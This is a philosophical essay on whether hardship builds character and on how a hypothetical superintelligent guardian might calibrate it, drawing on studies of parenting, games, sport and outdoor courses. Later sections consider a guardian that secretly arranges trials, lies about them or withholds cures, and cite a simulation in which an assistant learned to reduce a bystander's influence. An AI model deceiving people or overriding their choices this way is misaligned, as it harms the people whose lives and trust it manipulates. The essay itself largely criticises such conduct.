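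Protection can also work very well. Children up to age ten have fewer injuries when adults watch them closely. Most playground deaths used to come from strangulation or from heads trapped in equipment. Children learned nothing useful from these dangers, and such deaths are now extremely rare, probably in part because of safety standards.

### Do protective parents make children anxious?

Overparenting, or helicopter parenting, means doing far more for children than is appropriate for their age, as when a mother phones a university to dispute her son's mark. Zhang and Ji (2023), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, combined 52 studies with 20,357 participants, whose average age was about 20. Overparenting correlated with depression at 0.15 and with anxiety at 0.14. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's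 Mental Health*, found similar correlations of 0.20 for depression and 0.16 for anxiety. Squaring these correlations shows that overparenting accounts for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in young people's depression and anxiety.

Even this may be an overestimate. In most of the studies, young people reported how their parents behaved, and someone who is depressed may remember a concerned parent as an interfering one. Hu and colleagues also found that people with more protective parents were slightly more satisfied with their lives (0.09), though this result came mainly from studies outside the West. Where families expect to depend on each other, a son may take a parent's call to his university as a sign of love.

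For younger children, researchers have looked at controlling or overprotective parents more generally. *Examining the association between parenting and childhood anxiety* (2007) combined 47 studies and found that all aspects of parenting together accounted for only 4 per cent of the differences in children's anxiety. *The relation between child and parent anxiety and parental control* combined 23 studies that observed families instead of relying on questionnaires. Parents were noticeably more controlling with anxious children (a difference of 0.58 standard deviations), but anxious parents were hardly more controlling than calm ones (0.08). So the child's anxiety may often lead the parent to take over.

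Studies that follow families over time suggest that children and parents influence each other. *Bidirectional effects of toddler temperament* reports on 166 children from age two to six. Fearful toddlers had more protective mothers and later showed more anxiety. Suppose a boy is terrified of a test and his father lets him stay home. Both feel better immediately, so the boy is more likely to panic before the next test and his father is more likely to give in. Zhang and Ji mention a study in which young adults' distress predicted later overparenting. *A Systematic Review of "Helicopter Parenting"* (Vigdal and Brønnick, 2022) looked at 38 studies and found none good enough to establish that the overparenting came first.

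An experiment can get round this problem by changing how parents behave. In 2020, Eli Lebowitz and colleagues at Yale University reported a trial with 124 anxious children aged 7 to 14. They randomly assigned some to cognitive behavioural therapy and, for the others, treated only the parents. These parents learned to stop helping their children avoid what frightened them, and to tell the children that they understood the fear and were confident the children could cope with it. Their children improved about as much as those who had therapy.

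The trial is stronger evidence than any of the correlations, although it had no untreated group and some children might have improved anyway. It shows that parents can help anxious children by protecting them less, but it doesn't show that protection made the children anxious in the first place. The parents also gave their children sympathy and encouragement, so a guardian that merely stopped helping frightened people would not be following their example.

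### Trigger warnings and peanuts

A trigger warning is a notice that what follows may distress the reader or viewer. The National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings* describes a disagreement about whether these warnings make people more sensitive, as Lukianoff and Haidt feared in a 2015 essay, or give them a useful choice. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of 12 studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. People who saw a warning felt more anxious beforehand, but the material upset them as much as it upset people who saw no warning. They were no more likely to avoid it and understood it equally well.

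Outside the laboratory, people don't seem to use trigger warnings to avoid material either. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning looked at the material anyway, mostly out of curiosity.

These results support neither side. The warnings don't prepare people, but they can hardly weaken people by encouraging avoidance when almost nobody avoids anything. Years of warnings might still teach people that they are fragile, but that is a guess, because the experiments measured reactions to a single warning.

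Lukianoff and Haidt introduce their argument with peanut allergy, where protection did cause harm. Doctors used to advise parents to keep babies at high risk of allergy away from peanuts. In 2015, George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues published a trial with 640 babies who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Until they were five, half avoided peanuts and half ate them every week. Among babies who showed no reaction to peanut in a skin test at the start, 13.7 per cent of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at five, compared with 1.9 per cent of those who ate them. Among babies who showed a mild reaction, the figures were 35.3 and 10.6 per cent.

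The peanut trial was large and randomised, with a dramatic result, and it shows that sensible people can cause a problem by trying to prevent it. But it is a weak analogy for hardship in general. Peanuts are harmless to most people, and the babies' immune systems had to learn to tolerate them. Bullying and car crashes are harmful, and a child should not learn to ignore them. The researchers also excluded babies who reacted strongly to the skin test, because peanuts might have been dangerous for them.

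Exposure can also weaken the immune system. Catching measles protects a child from catching it again, but it can destroy much of the child's immunity to other infections. Exposure to lead doesn't make children resistant to lead poisoning. Whether exposure strengthens people depends on what they are exposed to, and researchers have to find out case by case, as they did with peanuts.

### What good parents do, and whether adults need it

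Good parents remove hazards and leave risks. Brussoni and colleagues describe a similar approach to playgrounds, which the British government has endorsed. Inspectors consider how a danger could benefit children as well as how badly it could hurt them. They keep risks that children can see and learn from, such as changes in height and loose sticks, and remove hazards such as sharp edges and gaps that could trap a head.

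Good parents also let children choose their own risks. Beaulieu and Beno say that pushing children beyond what they are comfortable with isn't risky play, and they suggest waiting 15 to 30 seconds before stepping in. One researcher watched an eight-year-old girl in Ireland step onto the lowest branch of a tree and call it scary and exciting, while a seven-year-old boy climbed easily to the top. An adult who insisted on the same branch for both would have bored the boy or terrified the girl. The research on risky play therefore supports letting people face difficulties they choose, but offers very little support for imposing difficulties on them.

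As children become more competent, good parents gradually withdraw. They hold a toddler's hand, then watch from a bench, and later just want to know where the child is and when she will be home. Teachers can do the same within a single lesson. In the 1970s, the psychologist David Wood and colleagues compared ways of teaching young children to build a wooden pyramid. Children later did best on their own when their tutor had given more help after each failure and less after each success.

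The first of these habits carries over easily to adults. Adults cannot see bacteria in water or a crack inside an aircraft wing, and hardly anyone thinks that clean water and aircraft inspections have weakened their character. A guardian would notice many more such hazards, and it could often turn them into risks just by telling people about them. A climber who knows that a branch is rotten can decide for herself whether to use it. This warning is more useful than a trigger warning because it gives her information she needs to stay safe.

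A guardian could also misuse the distinction between risks and hazards. Compared with a superintelligence, adults are bad at judging almost everything, including whom to marry and which career to choose. If a risk counted as a hazard whenever the guardian could judge it better, adults would have almost no risks left to take. The test for children is whether the child can understand the danger well enough to decide, not whether the parent understands it better. The same test would leave adults with most of their decisions. Adults also have a claim to make those decisions even if they learn nothing from them. Research on children can't show whether a guardian could ever legitimately override that claim.

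Of parents' habits, gradual withdrawal is the hardest to apply to a superintelligent guardian. Parents withdraw because their children will soon be as capable as they are and will probably outlive them. Adults would never catch up with the guardian, and if it lasted for ever they might never have to manage without it. But it might fail, and people who had forgotten how to grow food or treat the sick would then be in serious trouble, so they have good reason to keep practising such skills, as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot. They could practise without going hungry or falling ill, and the guardian could explain why it mattered and ask for volunteers.

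## Do obstacles still build character when people know they were designed?

People already volunteer for hardships they know somebody designed. Golfers know that a course designer put the bunkers there on purpose, and they still spend years learning to get out of them. Games and sports are therefore good evidence on whether calibrated adversity can work when the people facing an obstacle know that someone chose it and could have left it out.

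### What makes something a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka uses golf to explain the definition in *Games and the Good* (2006), a two-part paper with John Tasioulas. A game has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Players accept these rules because the rules make the activity possible. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin *ludus*, a game.

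A farmer who harvests his field by hand because he cannot afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would much rather have the machine. So a difficulty is a voluntary obstacle only if the person accepts it for the sake of the activity. If a guardian took away a farmer's harvester to make him stronger, his work would be harder, but it still wouldn't be a game.

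Suits imagined a utopia where machines supply everything people need. He argued that playing games would be everyone's main activity there, and that it is therefore the supreme good. One of his characters, for example, could order a house by telepathy but builds houses by hand because carpentry takes more skill. Suits ended the book with a doubt, however. His hero, the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, has a vision in which people decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and eventually ban the machines.

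### Why the struggle might be worth having

Hurka thinks games are good in themselves, though not the supreme good, partly because difficult achievements are good in themselves. He offers a simple way to score an achievement, which gives one unit for each goal a person reaches and one more for every other goal that served as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 units. If four of the goals are instead means to two others, two for each, and those two are means to a final goal, the total is 17. The four are worth 1 each, the two are worth 3 each and the last is worth 7. If the person fails at the last step, the score falls to 10. Losing therefore lowers the value of what a player achieves, even when the prize is worthless.

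Hurka adds that loving a good thing for what makes it good is also good, so someone who plays for the sake of the difficulty has this good as well. His example is the baseball player Pete Rose, whom people disliked for how much he would do to win. Late in a 1975 World Series game, Rose told the other team's coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played, and he said much the same after his team lost.

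However, a guardian would not always improve a game by making it harder. A colour-blind essayist for the Prindle Institute (2026) finds some video games harder than other players do. Winning may be a greater achievement for the essayist, but an option for clearer colours would not make the games worse.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a different account in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Some people play because they value winning, but others engage in what Nguyen calls striving play, temporarily taking up the aim of winning because they want the struggle. In Twister, for example, falling over is the funniest part, but only if the players are really trying to stay up. Nguyen thinks much of the value of striving play lies in aesthetic experiences, such as the elegance of a move that exactly solves a problem. Hurka (2022) agrees that games provide these experiences and that these are worth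 having, but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. The two accounts are compatible, and *Games and the Good Life* warns against expecting a simple answer to what is good about games, any more than to what is good about fiction.

Nguyen's most useful point for a guardian is that people can know a goal is invented, care little about it the next morning, and still try as hard as they can. So knowing that someone designed an obstacle doesn't by itself make people half-hearted or resentful. But game players have chosen to play, unlike a student who finds out that someone arranged for her to fail an exam.

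### Games in a world without problems

In "High Challenge" (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games instead. The games still take effort, so programmers write software to help with the hard parts, until the player does nothing but stare forever at a screen showing "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky thinks the effort and the result both have to be real. In a running race, it matters that the other runners are real people who might each lose, and an outside power would spoil the race by picking the winner.

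He makes an exception for goals that matter more than pursuing them. If a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and a superintelligence offers one for thirty dollars, the researcher should take it, however much fun the search was. By this reasoning, a guardian should let people lose races but save patients their doctors would otherwise lose.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines that machines take everyone's job. People could still exercise and study, but he supposes that even this becomes pointless, because tiny machines can train people's muscles while they sleep and an AI can edit knowledge directly into their brains. AI could still design absorbing tasks for people, which would give them what he calls artificial purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander considers some options in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. People could climb Everest and regard being carried up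 by machines as cheating, just as climbers today regard using a helicopter. If a climber wants the climb to matter to somebody, another person could vow to be sad unless it succeeds. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and suggests that playing for a community that cares about the result would be more natural, much as football teams already play for their supporters.

A common worry is that none of this would do any good. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and in Bostrom's world people's efforts wouldn't do that. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, who reviewed the book, finds the discussion highly effective but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, or show how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.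 Hurka accepts that something would be missing. People in a utopia could go through the procedures of medicine as a game, but a button could have cured everyone they cured. He thinks we should admire Tiger Woods less than Nelson Mandela for the same reason.

Alexander also doubts that sport would survive if people understood everything. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, whoever followed the programme most closely would win, and someone who missed a session for his mother's funeral would lose. Such a contest would be dull to watch, but predicting a result is different from choosing it, and the lifter would still have to lift the weight. Similarly, most people who run a marathon know that they can't win and can guess their time quite closely, but they still have to run the 26 miles.

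### What outdoor courses change

Games can be good in themselves without improving the people who play them. Outdoor courses are a useful test of whether designed obstacles build character, because their organisers set out to improve people and the participants know it. Kurt Hahn and Lawrence Holt founded Outward Bound in Britain in 1941 to develop the character of young men through challenges in wild places. It has since spread to more than 30 countries and shifted its aim from character to personal growth, according to *Outward Bound and Outdoor Adventure Education* (Mateer, Pighetti and colleagues, 2022).

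John Hattie and colleagues combined 96 studies of adventure programmes in *Adventure education and Outward Bound* (1997). They found an average gain of 0.34 standard deviations by the end of a programme on measures such as self-concept, leadership and locus of control (how far people think they control what happens to them). Most of the studies compared the same people before and after, so this means the average participant finished with a higher score than about 63 per cent of participants had at the start. Participants had gained another 0.17 standard deviations by later follow-ups, whereas the benefits of most educational programmes fade.

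According to Education Week (1997), Hattie and colleagues suggested that the programmes worked because they set difficult goals, arranged tasks so that participants could reach those goals, and gave more feedback than an ordinary classroom. This is calibration, and the programmes worked even though nobody hid it. But results varied widely, and were better for longer programmes and older participants.

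People often feel pleased with themselves after a hard week with new friends, so researchers also need to know what would have happened without the adventure. *A Meta-Analysis of Adventure Therapy Outcomes and Moderators* (Bowen and Neill) combined 197 studies of programmes that use outdoor challenges as therapy. Participants improved by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for people in other programmes and 0.08 for people who had no treatment. The adventure therapy participants kept their gains afterwards. If the groups were similar to begin with, the adventure itself did some good.

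Newer reviews are more cautious. *Outdoor adventure education for adolescent social and emotional wellbeing* (Down, Picknoll and colleagues, 2024) found that teenagers who went on courses gained in resilience, self-esteem and sense of belonging compared with those who did not. It found no change in overall wellbeing or in self-efficacy, the belief that one can manage what one has to do, and it rated the credibility of the evidence as very low. *Impact of outdoor and nature-based interventions on self-efficacy* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies with 1,356 young people and found a large gain in self-efficacy, of 0.80 standard deviations. But the smaller studies had the largest gains, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this, the gain fell to 0.18 and was too small to distinguish from chance. The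 Education Endowment Foundation's *Outdoor adventure learning* found no independently evaluated studies of effects on schoolwork.

Almost none of these measures assess virtue. Someone can come home from a mountain convinced that he is a good leader and still be a bad one. In the Outward Bound studies that Mateer and colleagues reviewed, every purely quantitative study relied on self-report questionnaires. Such reports may be unreliable, since Frazier's students reported growth that their own earlier answers contradicted.

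### Does sport make people more moral?

In *What Type of Character Do Athletes Possess*, Rudd and Stoll gave 595 American college students two sets of ten imaginary situations from sport. One set tested moral character by asking whether the students approved of gamesmanship, such as underhand ways of gaining an advantage. The other tested what they called social character, meaning loyalty, teamwork and self-sacrifice. Team athletes were more accepting of gamesmanship, averaging 20.75 on moral character against 27.51 for students who did not play college sport, a gap of about one standard deviation. But they scored higher on social character, by 28.47 to 23.30, or about 0.9 standard deviations.

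The size of the moral gap may be misleading, because women scored about seven points higher than men and the groups may have had different proportions of women and men. Athletes in individual sports scored 26.02, close to the non-athletes, so competition alone can't explain the low scores. The questions were also all about sport, so a hockey player who approves of intimidating a goalkeeper may still be considerate outside the game.

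In *Moral Reasoning in Athlete Populations*, Stoll and Beller report on about 90,000 people who took an earlier version of the test. Average scores for female athletes fell from the high 60s around 1990 to the low 50s after 1997, which Stoll and Beller take as a sign that women's sport is growing more callous. But at an American college that emphasised character, students who played for the college already scored lower on arrival than students who played only intramural sport, and both groups' scores fell over the next four years. So some of the difference between the groups comes from who takes up serious sport, and students' scores may fall for reasons unrelated to sport.

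Sport seems to make little difference, on average, to how people behave off the field. *Linking Sport Participation With Prosocial and Antisocial Behaviours in Adolescents* (Stanger, Backhouse and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies that found a correlation of 0.01 between playing sport and delinquency. In the paper's own survey of 456 British pupils aged 11 to 16, hours of sport had a correlation of only 0.09 with helping other people. But among pupils who thought their coach or teacher was good at encouraging things like fair play, those who played more sport were more helpful, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale for every ten extra hours a week. Among pupils with a low opinion of their coach, more sport went with more violence, though this link was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for differences between boys and girls.

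The people athletes play with seem to matter more than the sport itself. *The Relationship between Moral Climate of Sports and the Moral Behavior* (Spruit, Kavussanu and colleagues, 2018) combined 27 studies of 7,726 young athletes and found a correlation of 0.40 between the moral climate around them and how they behaved. Team-mates' attitudes had a stronger link with behaviour than coaches' did. Athletes may choose teams that suit them, and well-behaved athletes may think better of their coaches, so neither result proves that the people around athletes improve their behaviour. Still, a guardian that wanted a game to improve people should probably pay more attention to who else is playing than to how hard the game is.

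### Which virtues can a game exercise?

Persistence needs only difficulty and the possibility of giving up, so a violinist perseveres just as much if the composer made the concerto hard on purpose. Skill doesn't require a natural obstacle either. Solving a chess problem takes real understanding, even though the problem is entirely artificial.

Games also exercise honesty and fairness. A golfer alone in the trees can nudge her ball into a better position. Although the trees are only an obstacle in a game, moving the ball would really cheat people who trusted her. Because games offer real temptations, they can also corrupt people, which fits the mixed evidence on athletes.

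Courage is harder to supply, because it seems to need something at stake. A player who sends a knight to fight a dragon on a screen isn't brave, since she can start again if the knight dies. A footballer who takes the last penalty in a cup final needs some nerve, because he risks humiliation in front of millions. Fear without danger can be enough for a modest kind of courage, as when a person with a phobia picks up a harmless spider. But most people who knew that the guardian would catch them whenever they fell would have nothing to be brave about, like Hick's climber who floats to the ground.

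Hick's argument implies that compassion needs someone who is really suffering. G. E. Moore, whom Hurka cites, thought compassion for real pain was a greater good than compassion for imaginary pain, but pointed out that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Medical students practise breaking bad news to actors, but they do so to prepare for real patients.

Putting real suffering into the game would not help. Players agree to avoid the most efficient means to their goal, but a nurse ought to use the most efficient means to relieve a patient's pain. If she left the morphine in the cupboard to make her shift more challenging, she would be cruel, and her patient would not be playing a game. The guardian would likewise be cruel if it held back a cure from the sick woman next door to give her neighbour something to do, and she would not be playing either. When someone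 is hurt in an ordinary game, decent players stop. Footballers, for example, often kick the ball out of play so that an injured opponent can get help.

### When the danger is real

Mountaineering fits Suits's definition because climbers refuse easier ways up, yet a fall can kill them. People can therefore choose an obstacle they don't need and still have to be brave to face it. A climber on an icy ridge has as much to lose as a sailor caught in a storm. But the climber's goal is trivial, and a rescuer who crosses the same ridge to reach an injured stranger does something more admirable. Hurka can explain this difference, because the rescuer's success does some good beyond itself.

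Climbing also tests compassion. In May 2006 the British climber David Sharp lay dying near the top of Everest while about 40 people went past him. Some did not see him, some thought he was already dead, and a few tried to help. Later that month, four climbers on their way to the summit found Lincoln Hall, an Australian whose team had left him for dead. They abandoned the game of reaching the summit to look after him, and he survived. They had this opportunity for compassion only because his life was in danger.

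Bostrom briefly suggests that a utopia might contain zones where the machines would not rescue anyone. Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten review, calls this a bold proposal and asks about a climber who falls into a crevasse there and shouts that he has changed his mind. If climbers had a prearranged safe word that guaranteed rescue, they would be in little danger while they could still speak. Without one, the guardian would have to ignore a climber begging for his life.

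Climbers today carry radios and are not cowards for using them, because help may come too late or not at all. The problem is much more serious with a guardian, whose help would always come in time, but it affects only courage. People could still have plenty of opportunity to learn persistence, skill and fair play even if a guardian answered every call for help.

### What consent and the freedom to quit add

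The golfer differs from the farmer without a harvester because the golfer consented to the obstacles. People who consent to an obstacle have a reason to try, because they want the activity it makes possible. They can also match the difficulty to themselves, as children do when they decide how high to climb.

Persistence depends on the freedom to quit, even though some people will leave a character-building programme just before it would have done them good. A walker who keeps going when they could catch a bus home is persevering, whereas a prisoner on a forced march is only enduring it. Carrying on also shows very little unless quitting has some unpleasant consequence, even if only disappointment or a friend's annoyance. Quitting can be impossible high on a mountain, so climbers have to give much of their consent before they know how frightened they will be.

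Consent covers only the people who give it. A climber accepts the risk of a fall for himself, but his children did not agree to risk losing their father. Many of the Sherpas who carry loads up Everest do it to feed their families, so they are closer to Suits's farmer than to his golfer.

The same limit applies to becoming good slowly. If Bostrom's machines could give anyone patience overnight, spending forty years learning it, as Ruth did, would be an inefficient way to become patient. Someone who chose those years for the sake of the struggle would be taking up a voluntary obstacle, much like Suits's carpenter. That might be a fine way to live if the people she shouted at while learning had agreed to it, but Ruth practised on her children, who had not.

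## How could a superintelligence calibrate hardship without making people's efforts pointless?

People who choose their own obstacles can match the difficulty to themselves. A guardian that chose hardship for them would need to know a great deal about each person to do the same. It might also manage people's lives so well that nothing they did made any difference, a risk that a human teacher hardly has to think about.

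### A model of the right dose

The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a person who faces hardship *d* grows by 2*pd* − *d*², where *p* is the dose that suits that person best. This is the curve from the earlier hormesis example, except that the best dose now varies from person to person. Growth peaks at *p*² when *d* = *p*, and a dose of more than 2*p* leaves the person worse off than no hardship at all. Missing *p* in either direction reduces growth from that peak by (*p* − *d*)², so missing by 2 loses four times as much growth as missing by 1.

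Suppose a tough student has *p* = 3 and a more fragile one has *p* = 1. If the guardian gives both a dose of 2, the first grows by 8 and the second by 0. If it tailors the doses, they grow by 9 and 1, which raises the total from 8 to 10. But if it gives the fragile student the tough one's dose of 3, her growth is −3. If it confuses the two students and swaps their doses, the total is 2, compared with 8 when both get the same dose of 2.

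Tailoring therefore helps only when the guardian's mistakes about people are smaller than the differences between them. Each of these students is 1 away from the average. A guardian that tailored the doses but misjudged each student by 1 would get a total of 8, the same as the uniform dose. A superintelligence might judge people far more accurately than that, and it would need to, because the evidence on dosing suggests that the best amount depends on what people already know, how much control they have and how long they get to recover.

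### What the model leaves out

In the model, too much hardship is no worse than too little. In life, too much can do permanent harm. A storm that is too strong may kill a sailor, whereas a student whose exam was too easy can take a harder one next month. Suppose the guardian cannot tell whether someone's *p* is 1 or 3 and thinks both equally likely. In the original model, the best dose is 2. If overshooting is three times as bad as undershooting by the same amount, the best dose falls to 1.5. If overshooting could kill, the guardian should probably leave out that kind of hardship.

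The model also gives each person a fixed *p*, but people's capacities change, partly because of what they have been through. A student who copes well with a dose of 1 may be ready for 2 next year. A woman whose brother has just died may drop from 3 to 1, so that a dose that would have been ideal last month now harms her.

Finally, the model leaves out effects on other people. When a student fails, for example, the parents who lent her the fees are also affected. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that even well-meant attention to one person can easily disadvantage another. In their small simulated grid worlds, an AI assistant moved boxes for one simulated person while a bystander pursued other goals. The assistant learned to increase its user's influence, meaning how much the user's actions affected what happened next. Compared with a reference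 assistant that had not learned to favour the user, it reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the set-up. These worlds are very simple, and a benevolent guardian would not ignore bystanders on purpose, but it would still be ignoring them if it worked out the best dose of hardship for each person separately.

### When help takes over

Even perfectly calibrated hardship could leave people with nothing to do. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky approaches this problem through the legal principle that judges follow earlier decisions. The usual justification is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if the law is predictable. Judges do not have to make the world perfect if they give people a stable setting in which to improve their own lives.

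Yudkowsky thinks help from a much more powerful being can go wrong in two ways. It can be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect how things turn out, or people can trust it so much that they stop trying.

In his example of the first, an AI wants Maria to make at least $1,000,000. It foresees that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. Her work makes no difference to how much she ends up with, even though it is natural to say that she made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. If she had been going to do no work, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole $1,000,000.

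Now suppose the AI gives her $1,000,000 regardless of what she does, and she earns another $999,750. This gift is 4,000 times as large as the first AI's $250, yet it leaves her more in control of her life. The first AI tops up whatever she earns to $1,000,000, so earning more makes no difference to her total unless she passes that amount. Under the second AI, every dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total.

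An imagined sceptic in the essay objects that the first AI hands over $250 and leaves, so if Maria then stopped working she would have only $250. That would be true if she could surprise the AI, but its forecast was accurate, and it would have given her more if she had been about to stop working. The sceptic also complains that the value of a gift now depends on what the AI was thinking. An AI that gave her $1,000,000 because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750 would be back in control, although she would notice no difference. Yudkowsky accepts this. One of his readers suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less.

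*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain, and how reliably. If we ignore the paper's allowance for delay, power is log₂ Σ*C*², where *C* is the person's chance of attaining each possible goal by trying for it. Suppose Maria can choose among four levels of earnings. With the flat gift, she can reliably reach any of four final sums, which gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power over her wealth. With the AI that tops up her earnings, she can reach only one sum and has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Unpredictability also reduces power. A choice between two certain results gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, each with two results of its own, gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

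A guardian that adjusted hardship too closely to people's behavior could do to their characters what the first AI did to Maria's bank balance. Suppose it wants a student to reach a certain level of persistence, so it makes her exams easier when she slacks off and harder when she works. She will end up about equally persistent and successful whatever she does. Some racing games slow down the computer's cars whenever the player falls behind, and players who notice tend to feel there is little point in driving well.

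Setting the difficulty in advance would not be enough to prevent this, since Maria's AI also acted in advance. The guardian would have to fit the exam to the student's ability and ignore its forecast of how hard she will try. Teachers do this without thinking, because they can judge a student's ability but cannot predict how hard the student will work that week.

### Obstacles without disasters

In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Nate Soares agrees with an objection he often hears, that life would be terrible if AI solved every problem. He guesses that a good future would leave people with real decisions, real consequences and the chance to fail, but would end senseless death and keep brief lapses of judgement from having horrific, irreversible results. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) gives an example of more proportionate penalties. Touching a hot stove might cause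 a painful blister, but glancing away for two seconds would not put anyone in a wheelchair for life.

This would prevent the most excessive hardship and still give people reasons to be careful. A sailor who forgot to check a rope could lose his boat but not his life. This approach does not settle how serious the remaining consequences should be, and Soares does not claim to know. He thinks any list of philosophers' best guesses about the good life would be wrong, and that humanity should not attempt anything so subtle with its first powerful AIs.

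One of Soares's readers proposed that a superintelligence should think like a game developer. It would predict how difficult each person wants life to be, and arrange the world so that people could achieve any goal with a satisfying amount of effort. This fails when people want something only one of them can have, such as winning an election. And if enough effort guaranteed success, people would lose the chance to fail, which Soares wanted them to keep.

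### Whether to tell people

Hemmingsen imagines a society in which each person faces exactly the kind and amount of evil that best promotes their moral growth, and no other suffering. A guardian that calibrated hardship perfectly would create this society. Hick's argument from compassion implies that people who knew they lived in it would see no reason to fight evil, and so would stop growing. Hemmingsen concludes that if this knowledge discourages people, it will do so whether God or human reformers set the society up. The same would be true if a guardian had set it up.

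Maitzen (2009), in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, explains why people might reasonably stop helping. He imagines a painful vaccine that does every recipient more good than harm, pain included, and has no gentler alternative. Nobody has a duty to prevent those vaccinations. If all undeserved suffering benefited the sufferer in the same way, nobody would have a duty to prevent it either, even in the real case of a father who set fire to his six-year-old son. Since people obviously ought to save the boy, Maitzen concludes that not all such suffering can be beneficial. Hasker, whose views Kraay surveys, similarly worries that people might wonder why they should avoid hurting anyone if God would let them do only harm that served a purpose.

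Rob Lovering replies to Maitzen in *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?* (2011) that people can have a duty to prevent an act even if it benefits its victim. A passer-by should stop a robbery even if losing the money would have made the victim wiser. This reply supports a duty to stop wrongdoers, but it gives less support to a duty to help people who are ill, because a disease is not a wrongful act.

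Another reply is that the guardian might count on people's help when it decides how much hardship to allow. It might judge that a sick woman can bear her illness if her neighbour brings her meals. He should then bring them rather than leave her care to the guardian. But he is now in Maria's position, because if the guardian had foreseen that he would stay at home, it would have given the woman a milder illness. She suffers the right amount whatever he does. His help can reduce her suffering only if the guardian would let her suffer too much without it. Perfect calibration is therefore incompatible with help that changes how much someone suffers.

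Whether people would stop helping is uncertain. White and Willard, in *How Karma Harms and Helps Generosity Toward Those in Need*, studied 6,049 people in India, Singapore and the United States. Those who believed in karma were more likely to hold beliefs that justify social inequality, yet reminding people of karma made them more generous to others in financial trouble. Karma is an imperfect comparison because it treats misfortune as deserved, whereas the guardian's hardships are meant to be useful. In six studies closer to the guardian's problem, Zagefka (2022) found that people who thought disaster victims got used to suffering expected a new disaster to traumatise repeat victims less and were less inclined to help them. People who believed that the guardian never sent anyone more than they could bear might likewise assume that sufferers were coping.

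So the guardian has some reason to keep quiet, but its silence would deceive everyone about a central fact of their lives. Rowe's answer on God's behalf, that ignorance is better than pointless horrors, is harder to apply here. God can stay hidden, whereas people would know about the guardian and could ask whether it had arranged their misfortunes. It would have to lie or refuse to answer, and people could infer a good deal from a refusal.

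Yudkowsky considers a similar lie, in which a helper pretends it won't step in when things go badly. He says this did not work very well for the American central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but he thinks people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. If so, a successful lie would still deprive them of something they want.

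The guardian could take a middle course and announce that some hardships are trials without saying which. Companies do this when they warn employees that some of the suspicious emails they receive will be tests. Suppose a fraction *q* of all hardships are trials, helping someone in a trial does harm *c*, and helping someone in real trouble does good *b*. Helping a stranger then makes sense if (1 − *q*)*b* is greater than *qc*. If *b* is nine times *c*, people should keep helping until trials make up 90 per cent of all hardships. Compassion could therefore survive a great deal of calibration, but the guardian would have to leave at least a tenth of hardships truly harmful or lie about the proportion. The "victims" of that tenth would suffer so that everyone else still had reason to be compassionate.

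### Trials made for individuals

The guardian could arrange hardship in at least four ways. The table shows what each would mean for the student, the sailor and the sick woman next door.

| Design | The examination | The sea crossing | The illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret individual trials | The guardian quietly makes the paper harder for a student who would gain from failing | It sends a storm to suit the sailor, who blames the weather | It withholds a cure and pretends it has none |
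| Disclosed individual trials | It does the same and tells the student | It tells the sailor that the storm is for him | It tells the woman and her neighbour why she is still ill |
| Stable general rules with a floor | Everyone faces the same standard and can resit | The weather takes its course, but nobody drowns | It cures every grave illness and leaves colds alone |
| Chosen challenges | The student picks the level | The sailor decides when to sail and how much help to have | It cures the woman unless she asks it not to |

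Secret individual trials would teach people false lessons, even though they look best in the dose model because an accurate guardian could give everyone the ideal amount of hardship. A student who does not know that the guardian raised the standard may conclude that she has no talent and give up a career that would have suited her. Individual trials can also affect other people, since a storm made for one sailor will hit every other boat nearby. Hemmingsen points out that God could steer a society through coincidences that break no natural law, and a guardian might hide its work in a similar way. But it would only be hiding its responsibility, without God's reason of protecting people's freedom to disbelieve in him.

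Telling people that their hardships are trials is honest, and a student who knows that an exam is meant to stretch her can make better use of it. But disclosure also gives people a reason to seem weak. If stronger students get harder exams, a student who wants an easy year has an incentive to look fragile, or even to let herself become so. Soviet factory managers similarly held back production because a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. A superintelligence might detect students who faked weakness, but the weakness would be real in a student who had deliberately stayed weak.

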